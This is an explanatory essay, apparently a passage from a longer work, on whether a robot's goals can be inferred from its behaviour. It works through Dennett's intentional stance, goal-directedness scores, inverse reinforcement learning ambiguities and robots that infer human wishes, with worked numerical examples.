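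According to Dennett, a system has goals and beliefs if ascribing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour. He holds that a successful ascription picks out a real pattern, so goals are not just convenient fictions. Suppose someone logs a mower's position four times a second for an hour, which gives 14,400 pairs of coordinates. If "it heads for long grass until its battery runs low and then goes to the charger" lets you reconstruct most of the path, the log contains a regularity that would be there even if nobody noticed it. A log of random movements would have no such short description. Dennett accepts that the description will get some of the path wrong, and that a pattern can be real despite exceptions.

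He also argues that someone who ignored these patterns would miss something about the world. He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares. They would still miss a fact if they didn't see that many quite different movements would have placed the same order. A robot mower can similarly reach a patch of long grass by many routes, and a list of its wheel movements doesn't show what those routes have in common.

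The intentional stance is more than a way of speaking, because its predictions can be wrong. Suppose an observer assumes that the puck robots want a single pile. This correctly predicts that the scattered pucks will end up together, but wrongly predicts that the robots will leave a finished pile alone and will collect taller pucks if someone supplies them. The robots keep knocking pucks off the finished pile, and their sensors would register taller pucks as obstacles. An observer who knows the three simple rules in their program can predict all of this better, and so has a good reason to prefer the design stance.

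Realists such as Shea hold that goals are internal states, so they can accept that the pattern is real but deny that it is the goal. The previous section's examples illustrate their objection. The robot with stored coordinates, the robot with a table of velocities and the ball on a moulded floor can all reach the same point by nearly the same path, and "It is trying to reach that point" predicts each path equally well. The realist says this description gives the cause of the movement only for the first robot, since changing its stored coordinates would send it somewhere else.

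McFarland sets a similarly strict standard in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. An explicit representation needs both a user and a physically identifiable bearer of the information, and showing that a system behaves *as if* it had a goal does not establish that it has either.

A defender of Dennett can reply that the three systems do differ in behaviour if we include how they respond when someone alters their internal parts. But the stance then loses much of its appeal, because the observer has to open the robot and know which part to alter. The realist's objection is strongest when such an intervention is possible. If two robots would respond identically to every internal and external test, it is hard to see what difference the realist could claim between them.

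### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett's stance doesn't specify how much better a prediction has to be before it justifies ascribing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The observer chooses a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes that expresses a possible goal. MEG then measures how much better the observer can predict the system's actions by assuming it pursues this goal than by assuming it acts at random.

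The system may pursue the goal badly, so the observer needs a prediction for every level of competence. For each average utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, where a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. This adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal itself. For a single decision, the policy has the form

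π_β(a | s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, s))

U(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β sets the level of competence: at zero the policy is random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. If π is the system's actual policy and k is the number of available actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)]

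E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows π. When the system makes a series of decisions, one sums the terms for each decision and uses a version of π_β that accounts for later consequences.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

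1. A random prediction gives each direction a probability of ½. Using natural logarithms, its average score is log ½ = −0.69.
2. The goal-based policy moves towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). It matches the mouse best when this equals 0.8, which happens at β = log 2.
3. The average score of that prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. The difference is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

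The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse in the second row misses the cheese one time in five but still gets a positive score for the goal of reaching it. The measure therefore allows for failure, because the observer supplies the goal separately from the behaviour. If a system's goal were defined as whatever it achieves, no behaviour could count as failure.

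The last row is less intuitive, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score can reverse the sign when a system does worse than random.

MEG is also zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. A mower that returns to its shed whenever it rains has zero MEG for the goal of making it rain, even though its behaviour varies with the weather.

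If the observer doesn't know which goal to test, a computer can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. They made the task easier by enlarging the target region, and calculated the best policy for each size. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The policies always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the goal the researchers had set. An observer who took the highest-scoring goal to be the task would therefore have been wrong.

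The result also depends on which variables the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. To avoid this trivial result, the observer has to define goals over other variables, such as the positions of objects. If the observer leaves out the relevant variable, the score may be misleadingly low. For example, an observer who recorded a mower's position but not the height of the grass might find little sign of a goal.

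An observer who doesn't know the system's policy can estimate the score from records of its situations and actions, but finding policies for comparison requires running alternatives in the same environment or a good simulation. The calculation may also be too slow for complicated systems. The score applies only to the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that examining a system's internal workings might handle changes of situation better, but they consider behavioural measures more practical for now.

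The realist's objection to Dennett also applies to MEG. An observer who counted the rolling ball's possible directions as its actions would give it a high score for reaching the bottom of the moulded floor. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a realist could treat a high score as a reason to look inside a system without accepting that it amounts to having a goal.

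### Comparing robots built in different ways

The performance-based account is most useful when robots have little in common internally. The two door controllers steered so differently that their equations looked unrelated, but comparing outcomes shows that both could get a robot through a single gap and that only one could handle two gaps. That comparison was between controllers on the same robot, but the approach also works across different bodies as long as the observer describes success in terms of the world. For example, an observer can count how often a wheeled robot, a legged robot and a person get through a door, even though their sensors and movements have no common scale.

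Comparing MEG scores takes more care, because the maximum rises with the number of decisions and available actions. Dividing each score by its maximum only partly corrects for this. A robot with four actions, two of which are equally good, can reach only half of the maximum even if it never makes a mistake, because an observer can't predict from the goal which of the two it will choose. Describing the actions of the robots being compared at the same level of detail, such as "left" and "right" instead of individual motor commands, avoids some of this distortion.

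With these precautions, an observer can compare robots without first settling what a representation is. An owner can run the first section's three mowers on the same field for a summer and measure the grass they leave, even though philosophers may disagree about which of the three represents short grass.

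## Why behaviour alone leaves the task undetermined

An owner who has already specified a mower's task can measure the grass to see how well the mower does it. Inferring a robot's task from a record of what it did is harder, because many different tasks fit the same record.

### A lamp at the east wall

Suppose a robot starts each trial in the middle of a room, with a lamp against the nearest part of the east wall. The lamp stays there for 1,000 trials, and the robot ends up beside it in 950 of them. One observer thinks the robot's task is to reach the lamp, and another thinks it is to reach the east wall. Both assume that the robot succeeds at its task 95% of the time.

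Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how probable each one made the evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(record | lamp) / P(record | east wall)

Both hypotheses give a probability of 0.95 to a run that ends beside the lamp and 0.05 to a run that doesn't. The ratio is therefore 1 for every run, and 1 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is still 1. Someone who began by thinking the east wall four times as likely as the lamp should still think so at the end, and a million more trials wouldn't change that. (Nor could a training process that always left the lamp there favour one task over the other, which is one way trained robots come to pursue the wrong goal.)

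Then someone moves the lamp to the west wall, and the robot drives there. The probability of this was 0.95 under the lamp hypothesis and at most 0.05 under the east-wall hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is at least 19. The odds on the lamp hypothesis rise from 1:4 to at least 19:4, a probability of about 83% or more.

This one trial settles only the question the observers thought to ask. "Reach the brightest spot", "reach the warmest spot" and "reach the end of the white cable" also fit all 1,001 trials, and each would need its own test.

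A defender of the performance-based account can reply that performance includes what the robot would do in rooms it has never entered. On this view, the robot's complete behaviour determines its task, even though a limited record of that behaviour does not.

### Inferring a reward from a policy

Computer scientists have studied this reply as *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that maximises reward. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the policy and tries to recover the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found that this set is usually large.

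Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on where the robot is. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward at each position. P_π holds the probabilities of moving between positions under the policy, and P_a holds the same probabilities when the robot takes action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each position, which is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from there onwards. The condition is therefore that no other action would, on average, take the robot to a more valuable position.

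Suppose a robot in the lamp room always drives to the east half and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the value of the east half is R_E + 0.9R_E + 0.81R_E + … = 10R_E, and the value of the west half is R_W + 9R_E. The condition for this behaviour to be optimal then reduces to R_E ≥ R_W. Rewards of 1 in the east and 0 in the west satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, 0 and −5, and 0 and 0.

A reward of zero everywhere fits this policy, as it fits every policy, because a robot that gains nothing wherever it goes can't do better by behaving differently. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule this reward out. This barely weakens the performance-based account, because a reward that fits every policy doesn't predict any particular one. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness would give this reward a score of zero.

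Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, matters little because it only changes the scale on which they are measured. Amin and Singh call the inability to tell such rewards apart *representational* unidentifiability. They reserve *experimental* unidentifiability for rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x of a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. By moving the walls, an experimenter can show that y is rewarding, and can also find that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

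One ambiguity survives every change of walls. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, summarise their result. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add a bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *reward shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. If Φ is 0 in the west half and 10 in the east half, the robot gains 9 for driving east and then loses 1 for every step it stays there. Starting from the west half, its discounted total from the bonus is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as if it had stayed put, so the bonus can't affect its choice.

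One might say that the robot likes arriving at the lamp and dislikes staying there if the reward includes the bonus, but that it likes being there if the reward does not. A defender of the performance-based account can answer that two rewards specify the same result if they rank every course of action in the same order, and this seems right.

### A lamp-seeker or an incompetent lamp-avoider

All of this assumes that the robot is good at getting what it is after. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's competence and bias. They were writing about people, but their proof applies to any policy. The lamp robot's behaviour, for instance, fits each of these pairs:

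| Planner | Reward | What the robot would be |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best course of action | +1 at the lamp | A competent lamp-seeker |
| Picks the worst course of action | −1 at the lamp | A lamp-avoider that always gets it wrong |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | A machine that is after nothing |
| Picks the largest immediate reward | 1 for whatever movement it in fact makes | A machine that is after exactly these movements |

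The second row works because a planner that minimises −R makes the same choices as one that maximises R. The pairs produce the same behaviour in every possible room, so moving the lamp can't show which is correct. The choice between them still matters, because someone who wanted to help the robot would put lamps in its path on the first reading and remove them on the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. The last two rows take little more than a description of the behaviour itself, and the second row adds only the minus signs to the first. They also conjecture that a sensible description of a person's biases would be longer than these degenerate ones. This may not hold for a simple robot, whose sensible description could be very short, but simplicity would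 still not favour seeking the lamp over avoiding it badly.

They conclude that observation alone can't supply the *normative assumptions* an observer needs, which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a likely reward. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share such assumptions.

Even complete behaviour therefore doesn't determine the task without a further assumption, that the robot is competent. A defender can say that this assumption is harmless, because attributing a task to something already means treating it as fairly competent. Dennett's intentional stance includes this assumption from the start. This reply deals with the second row in ordinary cases, but some robots are systematically incompetent. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to keep away from lamps but connects its two motors the wrong way round, so that it steers towards them.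 An observer who assumes competence will call it a lamp-seeker, while the engineer will call it a lamp-avoider with crossed wires.

### How far experiments and assumptions narrow the choice

An observer who can assume some competence can rule out many possible rewards. Cao and colleagues assume an agent that chooses partly at random but favours better actions, with a known degree of randomness. A robot with 100 positions and five actions has 500 unknown rewards, one for each action at each position. The probabilities of its actions at any position must add up to 1, so its policy supplies four independent numbers per position, or 400 in all, which leaves 100 free. Observing the same robot in a second, sufficiently different environment reduces these to a single constant, which has no effect on behaviour.

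*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". For 100 positions, the two environments together produce a system of equations in 200 unknowns, whose matrix must have rank 199 for the reward to be determined up to a constant. When two environments barely pass the test, small errors in estimating the robot's behaviour can cause large errors in the reward.

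Amin and Singh assume a perfectly optimal agent and an experimenter who can connect positions in any way. The experimenter first splits 100 positions into 50 pairs, has the robot choose between the two positions in every pair at once, and keeps the ones it chooses. Seven rounds of this find the best position, and another seven find the worst. At each remaining position, the robot then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst position. The experimenter adjusts the probabilities to find the gamble that is worth as much to the robot as staying. Seven rounds, each halving the error, bring it below 1% of the difference in value between the best and worst positions. The procedure takes about 21 experiments.

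Real experimenters have less control. When Amin and Singh allowed changes only to the walls of a 10 × 10 maze, the best method using a single maze still made large errors: its largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5, when the highest reward was 10. The choice of maze also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two layouts with the same features, where a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first. Behaviour in a fixed environment also doesn't determine the rewards for situations the robot never encounters, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for partly random agents.

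Partial knowledge of an agent's reward is enough for some purposes. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, aims to recover only as much of another agent's reward as matters for dealing with it strategically.

These results depend on the assumption about competence being close enough to the truth. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how close it must be. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the robot departs from it at all. An observer who assumes the robot chooses partly at random is much safer, and can work out which policies would be best for the robot's reward as long as its most frequent action in each situation is the best one. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) can also use evidence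 from agents that do worse than this, but only if someone states how far each one falls short.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about using an inferred reward in a new environment. Suppose that driving east on a slippery floor takes a robot to the lamp nine times in ten and to the top of the stairs once in ten, and that the robot prefers this to a reward of 7 for staying put. A reward of 10 for the lamp and 0 for the stairs gives an average of 9, which explains the choice. So does a reward of 0 for the lamp and 90 for the stairs. If the floor gets more slippery and the robot reaches the lamp only half the time, the averages become 5 and 45, so the robot should stay put under the first reward but not under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in where actions lead, however small, some rewards that fitted the old behaviour differ by the maximum possible on the measure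 they use. This is a worst case, and an observer with good reason to think that robots don't seek out stairs could rule out the second reward.

### A robot that cannot fail

If a robot's task is whatever it does, the robot with crossed wires is working perfectly, even though it seems to be malfunctioning. Scott Alexander's post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* gives a more detailed case, a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera and measures the colour of the image. Where the blue component passes a threshold, it fires a laser and moves on. In a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram on every visit, with no effect. If someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, it shoots yellow objects instead.

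If the robot's task is to destroy blue objects, it fails in both situations. An observer could instead fit everything the robot does by saying that its task is to fire at whatever registers as blue, but then it fails in neither. Alexander considers a longer description, in which the robot minimises whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. He compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding detail to a formula until it passes through every data point. Each detail added to the task description improves the fit by removing a way the robot could fail.

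Comparing the robot's behaviour with its own earlier record would explain what happens with the lens, since the robot shot blue objects before someone fitted the lens. It wouldn't explain what happens with the hologram, because the robot has never dealt with one correctly. Comparing the robot with others of the same model doesn't help with the hologram either, because they all run the same program.

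Philosophers of biology have an answer to a similar problem, which is how to tell an organ's function from its other effects. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On theories that Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed, the heart's function is to pump because pumping, unlike the noise, helped keep earlier animals alive, which is why animals still have hearts. Since the function comes from this history, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping and can therefore be said to malfunction.

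By the same reasoning, Alexander's robot has a task. He imagines that the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. If the engineers chose the camera and the threshold because these would pick out the uniforms, then the robot's function is to hit uniforms and shooting a hologram is a failure, even if nothing inside the robot represents a uniform.

This reply concedes a lot to the designer's viewpoint. If an art college built an identical machine for a light show, in which it was supposed to fire at blue projections, the two robots would do the same things in every room, but shooting the hologram would be a failure for one and a success for the other. An observer who knew everything that both robots did and would do couldn't tell which was which. Anyone who takes the standard from design history therefore has to give up the performance-based account's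 claim that a sufficient record leaves no further fact about a robot's task. Alexander likewise writes that minimising blue was the department's goal, and that assigning it to the robot is "a confusion of levels".

The history of selection does not always identify a robot's task without reference to a designer's intentions. Nobody designed the circuit of the Sussex robot that approached a white triangle, and its ancestors were selected because they approached the triangle too. But they also approached a slanted edge, which was always part of the triangle in those trials. Their selection therefore can't show which of the two the robot's task involves, just as 1,000 trials couldn't separate the lamp from the east wall. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem in frogs, which snap at small dark moving things that are usually flies. One can say that the researchers meant to reward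 the triangle, but that relies on the designer's viewpoint again.

The representation-based account also fails to identify a task for Alexander's robot, which represents none and so has none to fail at. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai describes a robot that behaves the same way but has an internal goal. This robot models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and gives blue cells a negative score. If it shoots the hologram and the blue remains, its prediction has failed, so it has made an error by its own standard as well as the designer's. But Wei Dai asks what such a robot "actually wants", given that the world isn't a flat grid of coloured cells. An internal goal provides a standard for success only if someone can work out what in the world would satisfy it.

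### Units of behaviour and unnoticed cues

Every calculation so far has started from a list of states and actions that the observer has to draw up. If the observers in the lamp room had logged only the robot's position, its trip to the west wall would have looked like another of the 5% of runs that went wrong.

*Embodied Cognitive Science* describes dividing behaviour into units as a notorious problem in psychology and in ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Researchers have to divide it somehow, and Pfeifer and Scheier ask only that they state that the categories are the observer's. An observer who treats each unit as an internal action must also explain how the robot selects one action at a time, although some robots make no such selection.

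The choice of units can change a robot's score. Suppose the lamp robot reaches the lamp, bumps into the wall, backs away and returns, over and over for ten minutes. If each trip is a unit, the robot succeeds dozens of times. If each ten-minute trial is a unit and the robot has to be at the lamp when a bell rings, it might succeed in half the trials. If it has to stay at the lamp for the whole trial, it always fails.

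Dennett prefers the description that predicts best, which works when descriptions lead to different predictions. These three are equally accurate accounts of the same movements, so the choice between them depends on what somebody wants from the robot. An owner can settle it by stating a condition of the world and a time, such as short grass on Saturday morning. Observers can then measure success without agreeing on units, but they will have learned the task from the owner rather than from the robot's behaviour.

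Predictions are more useful when success depends on a cue that nobody has noticed. Clever Hans, the horse in Riegler's discussion of understanding, relied on such a cue to stop tapping at the right moment. As long as the audience knows the answer, "he works out the answer" and "he stops when the people watching him react" fit the same performances, as with the lamp and the east wall. But Hans's admirers hadn't thought of the second hypothesis, and a calculation of odds can't favour a hypothesis that nobody has included. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst told the two apart by having people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans usually failed.

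This mistake is easier to make with robots, because their senses differ from ours. Pfeifer and Scheier note that infrared sensors work well in the dark, but daylight, which contains infrared, may interfere with them. People can't see infrared, so someone who tests such a robot only in the evening may conclude that it can avoid obstacles in any light, without considering that it may need darkness to do so.

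Testing a robot in many rooms, at different hours and with different people would reveal its dependence on darkness even if no one suspected it. These tests wouldn't reveal a cue that always comes with the target. A triangle has a sloping side in every room, so the Sussex robot could pass any number of them. To tell whether the robot is responding to the triangle or just the edge, someone has to show it a sloping edge that belongs to another shape. The easiest way to think of that test is to look inside the robot to see which parts of the image it uses.

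## Robots that infer the task from a person's behaviour

A robot can also be the observer. To help someone, it has to infer what they want from their behaviour, then represent that well enough to act on it. For such a robot, recognising a task and singling one out are two steps of the same job, whereas for a mower they are separate matters.

### McFarland's sheepdog

McFarland imagines such a robot in the extract on OUPblog, a sheepdog robot that can round up sheep by itself. The shepherd can only order it to go faster or slower. A type-I robot's top priority is keeping the flock together, so it matches its speed to the slowest sheep.

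One day a sheep is lame, and the shepherd wants to leave it behind. She orders the robot to speed up. It goes slightly faster, then slows down. She repeats the order, and nothing happens. Then the robot suddenly accelerates, leaves the lame sheep and rounds up the others. The designer later explains that this was a type-II robot, which is like type I "but a bit more intelligent".

McFarland asks whether the robot realised what the shepherd wanted. The designer's answer doesn't settle this, because a much simpler change would have had the same effect. If type II were type I with an extra rule to ignore the slowest sheep after two orders to speed up, it would abandon the lame sheep at the same moment. The repeated order would be what Ward calls a trigger, and the robot would represent nothing about the shepherd.

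The shepherd could test this by repeating the order when all the sheep are healthy but a storm is coming and she wants the whole flock home quickly. The robot with the extra rule would leave the slowest healthy sheep out in the storm, while a robot that had inferred her wish on both days would keep the flock together. She could also try a narrow lane with the lame sheep at the front, where going faster can't leave it behind. A robot that represents the result she wants might let the sheep out through a side gate. A designer could also write rules for storms and lanes, but each would cover only a case that somebody had foreseen. An engineer with access to the program could look for a state that represents the shepherd's wish, change it, and see whether the robot treats the lame sheep differently.

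McFarland compares the robot with his dog Border, who yips and stares at him when she wants something. The yip could mean water, food or the door, and he works out which from the context. The word "faster" is just as uninformative by itself, so the robot would also have to interpret it using what it knows about the situation.

### Calculating what the shepherd wants

The robot could do this with Bayes' rule, which the observers in the lamp room also used. Suppose it considers two wishes, with these invented numbers:

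| | Faster, together | Leave the lame one |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any repeat | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the shepherd repeats the order | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A repeat is unlikely under the first wish because the shepherd can see that the flock is already going as fast as it can. After one repeat, the probability of the second wish is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

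After two repeats the probability is 0.064 / 0.073 ≈ 0.88. A robot that acts on the more probable wish would therefore speed up only after the second repeat. If losing a sheep by mistake is much worse than a slow walk home, the designer might require a probability of 0.95, which takes a third repeat.

The calculation assumes that each repeat is independent evidence. If the shepherd says everything three times out of habit, the later repeats add very little. The answer also depends on the *prior*, which is the probability the robot starts with:

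| Prior for "leave the lame one" | After one repeat | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

The robot in the first row behaves like type I, and no number of orders will change what it does. The last row uses a uniform prior, as *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) does for a robot that works with or against a person. Here, a uniform prior would make the robot abandon a sheep after a single repeat, so it is not a neutral choice.

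The robot also needs a source for the probabilities of a repeat. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same kind of formula as MacDermott and colleagues' measure, with costs instead of utilities and β again standing for competence. A person's probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the cost of the best plan that starts with that action. Suppose the shepherd's only options are to repeat the order or stay silent, and 0.8 and 0.1 were calculated with β = 1. If she is less consistent and β is 0.5, those probabilities become 0.67 and 0.25, and two repeats raise the probability of the second wish to only 0.44 instead of 0.88. The robot's conclusion therefore depends on how competent it assumes she is.

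A robot can use the same formulas to infer a person's beliefs along with her goal. For example, the shepherd may want the flock together but not have noticed that a sheep is lame. If the robot adds this third possibility to its list, with a prior of 0.1 taken from the first wish and the same 0.8 probability of a repeat, the same orders lead to a different result. After two repeats, "leave the lame one" and "she hasn't noticed" each have a probability of 0.47. More repeats will never separate them, although they call for opposite actions.

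A robot can look for better evidence of a person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans*, the robot calculates which situations would make a person act differently depending on her goal. For example, the sheepdog could drive the lame sheep into the shepherd's view and see whether she still repeats the order. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), the robot does the jobs that would help with almost any goal, leaving the person with the jobs that reveal her own.

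The robot can also ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a kitchen robot that hears "I want a quick Italian dinner", sees the person boil water and fetches pasta. When it can't tell which pasta dish she wants, it asks whether she would like red or white sauce. It asks whenever

−Σ p(g) log p(g) > C × log n

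The left side is the *entropy* of the robot's beliefs about the goal g, which is highest when all goals are equally likely. On the right, n is the number of plausible goals, and C measures how disruptive an interruption is, which is high just after the robot asks a question and then falls. For the sheepdog with two wishes, the entropy is 0.69 after one repeat and 0.37 after two. If C is 0.6, the threshold is 0.42, so the robot would ask after the first repeat and act without asking after the second.

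Ghose and colleagues report that their method made fewer mistakes than methods that used only words or only actions, in simulated cooking and in a proof-of-concept trial with a real robot. But the entropy measures only how the robot divides its belief among the goals it has considered. If a sheepdog had never considered that the shepherd might not have noticed the lame sheep, it would be fairly sure of the goal after two repeats and would leave the sheep behind without asking.

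### When the right goal is missing

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup. A person pushes the arm down because she wants cups to stay close to the table. None of the robot's possible objectives involves distance from the table, so standard Bayesian inference would pick the wrong objective that best fits the push, however poorly.

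Bobu and colleagues' robot infers β together with the objective. If the push scores poorly under every objective on the list, the most probable value of β is low. They call β the robot's *situational confidence* and treat a low value as a sign that the list is incomplete. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learned less from corrections that didn't fit any of its objectives, which significantly reduced unintended learning.

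A type-I sheepdog could use the same warning. With only "faster, together" on its list, it would remain certain of that wish after any number of orders. But two repeats have a probability of only 0.01 under that wish, so the robot has reason to suspect that the shepherd has a wish that isn't on the list. The warning doesn't identify the missing wish, and it can be false, since a clumsy push looks much like a push for an unknown reason. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error. A long list may contain a wrong objective that explains the push fairly well, so that the robot mistakes a gap in its list for a little noise. They expect that only much more input from the person can expose such a gap.

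A robot can also generate its own hypotheses about what a person is trying to do. Ghose and colleagues have a language model propose goals and revise them as the person acts. Earlier Bayesian methods typically considered only a fixed set of goals or simple symbolic ones, so *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) expresses a person's intent as a short program, which can include subgoals and rules about order. These methods reduce the risk that the person's actual goal is missing from the robot's hypotheses, but many programs can fit the same behaviour, and the robot still needs a way to judge which one matches the person's intent.

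### Learning a task by watching

A person can teach a robot a task by deliberately demonstrating it. Copying the person's joint angles doesn't work, because a robot's body has different proportions and moves differently. Katsushi Ikeuchi and his colleagues therefore developed *learning from observation*, in which the robot extracts what to do and works out separately how to do it. *Describing Upper Body Motions based on the Labanotation for Learning-from-Observation Robots* (Ikeuchi, Yan and colleagues, 2016) explains the method with two cubes, A and B. The robot represents four states: A on B, B on A, A to the left of B, and B to the left of A.

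1. Before the demonstration, the designer stores *task models*, each of which links a change of state to the movement that produces it.
2. The robot watches a person and recognises the state before and after a movement, for instance "A to the left of B" and then "A on B".
3. It finds the task model for that change, which is "put A on B".
4. It performs the movement in a way that suits its own arm.

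Ikeuchi and colleagues define a task as a movement that produces one particular change of state. This is close to defining a task by its result, since the robot can use any trajectory that, for instance, leaves object A on object B. The fixed states also filter out small errors in what the robot sees, and robots with different bodies can share the same task models.

The robot can't recognise a change that its states don't describe. If the person puts A behind B, none of the four states fits. If she lifts A, checks underneath it and puts it back, the state is the same before and after, so the robot finds no task. If she stacks the cubes to make room on the table, the robot learns to stack cubes, which wouldn't help if a book were in the way.

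Ikeuchi and colleagues applied the method to dance, using Labanotation, a written notation for body movements. The robot records a pose whenever part of the dancer's body briefly stops, and assigns it one of a limited number of directions and heights, so slightly different gestures can get the same symbol. Simple interpolation between poses could produce movement considerably different from the dancer's, and using stored examples of intermediate gestures brought the movement closer. Leaving out the path makes sense when the task is moving cubes, but in a dance the path may be part of what the teacher wants.

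### Learning a task by taking part

In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration, Generalization and Practice in Human-Robot Domains* (Nicolescu, 2003), the robot follows its teacher through the task instead of watching from one place. It therefore experiences the task through its own sensors and doesn't have to translate the teacher's movements into its own. It already has three skills: tracking a coloured target to a given distance and angle, picking up an object, and dropping it. Each skill has an explicit description of its goal. During the demonstration, the robot continually checks which goals are met, and when one becomes met, it adds that skill to its representation of the task. Afterwards it compares when each goal was met to work out which steps must come first and which conditions must last, such as holding a box while driving to the destination.

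In one experiment the teacher led the robot to a box, gave it the box, walked between two coloured targets and took the box back at a third. The robot had no concept of a gate, so it recorded two steps that took it through the gap: tracking the yellow target until that target was on one side of it, then tracking the blue target until that one was on the other side. It also recorded "drop" as the first step, because its gripper was empty at the start and the goal of dropping was therefore already satisfied. This extra step happened to be useful if the robot later started with something in its gripper.

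| Task | Correct representation learned | Correct execution |
|---|---|---|
| Visit six targets in order | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Slalom round four targets | 8 of 8 | 17 of 20 |
| Carry a box through a gate | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two columns show why an observer shouldn't judge what a robot has learned from its performance alone. The robot learned the slalom correctly every time, but in some runs it lost sight of the next target or turned back to one it had passed. Someone who saw only those runs might have blamed the teaching.

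Like Ikeuchi's robots, this one can recognise only what its designer prepared it for. Nicolescu says it can't observe or learn from actions it has no representation for. It learns the order of steps but not their duration, so a teacher can't get it to learn to follow a wall for ten seconds. It also tends to treat everything it notices as part of the task. To reduce this, the teacher can signal "here" at important moments. With these signals, the robot learned and performed a similar task correctly in nine of ten trials with irrelevant targets nearby. In the tenth, it learned the right steps but with a wrong value, and went to two targets and around them instead of passing between them. The teacher can also give more demonstrations or correct the robot while it practises.

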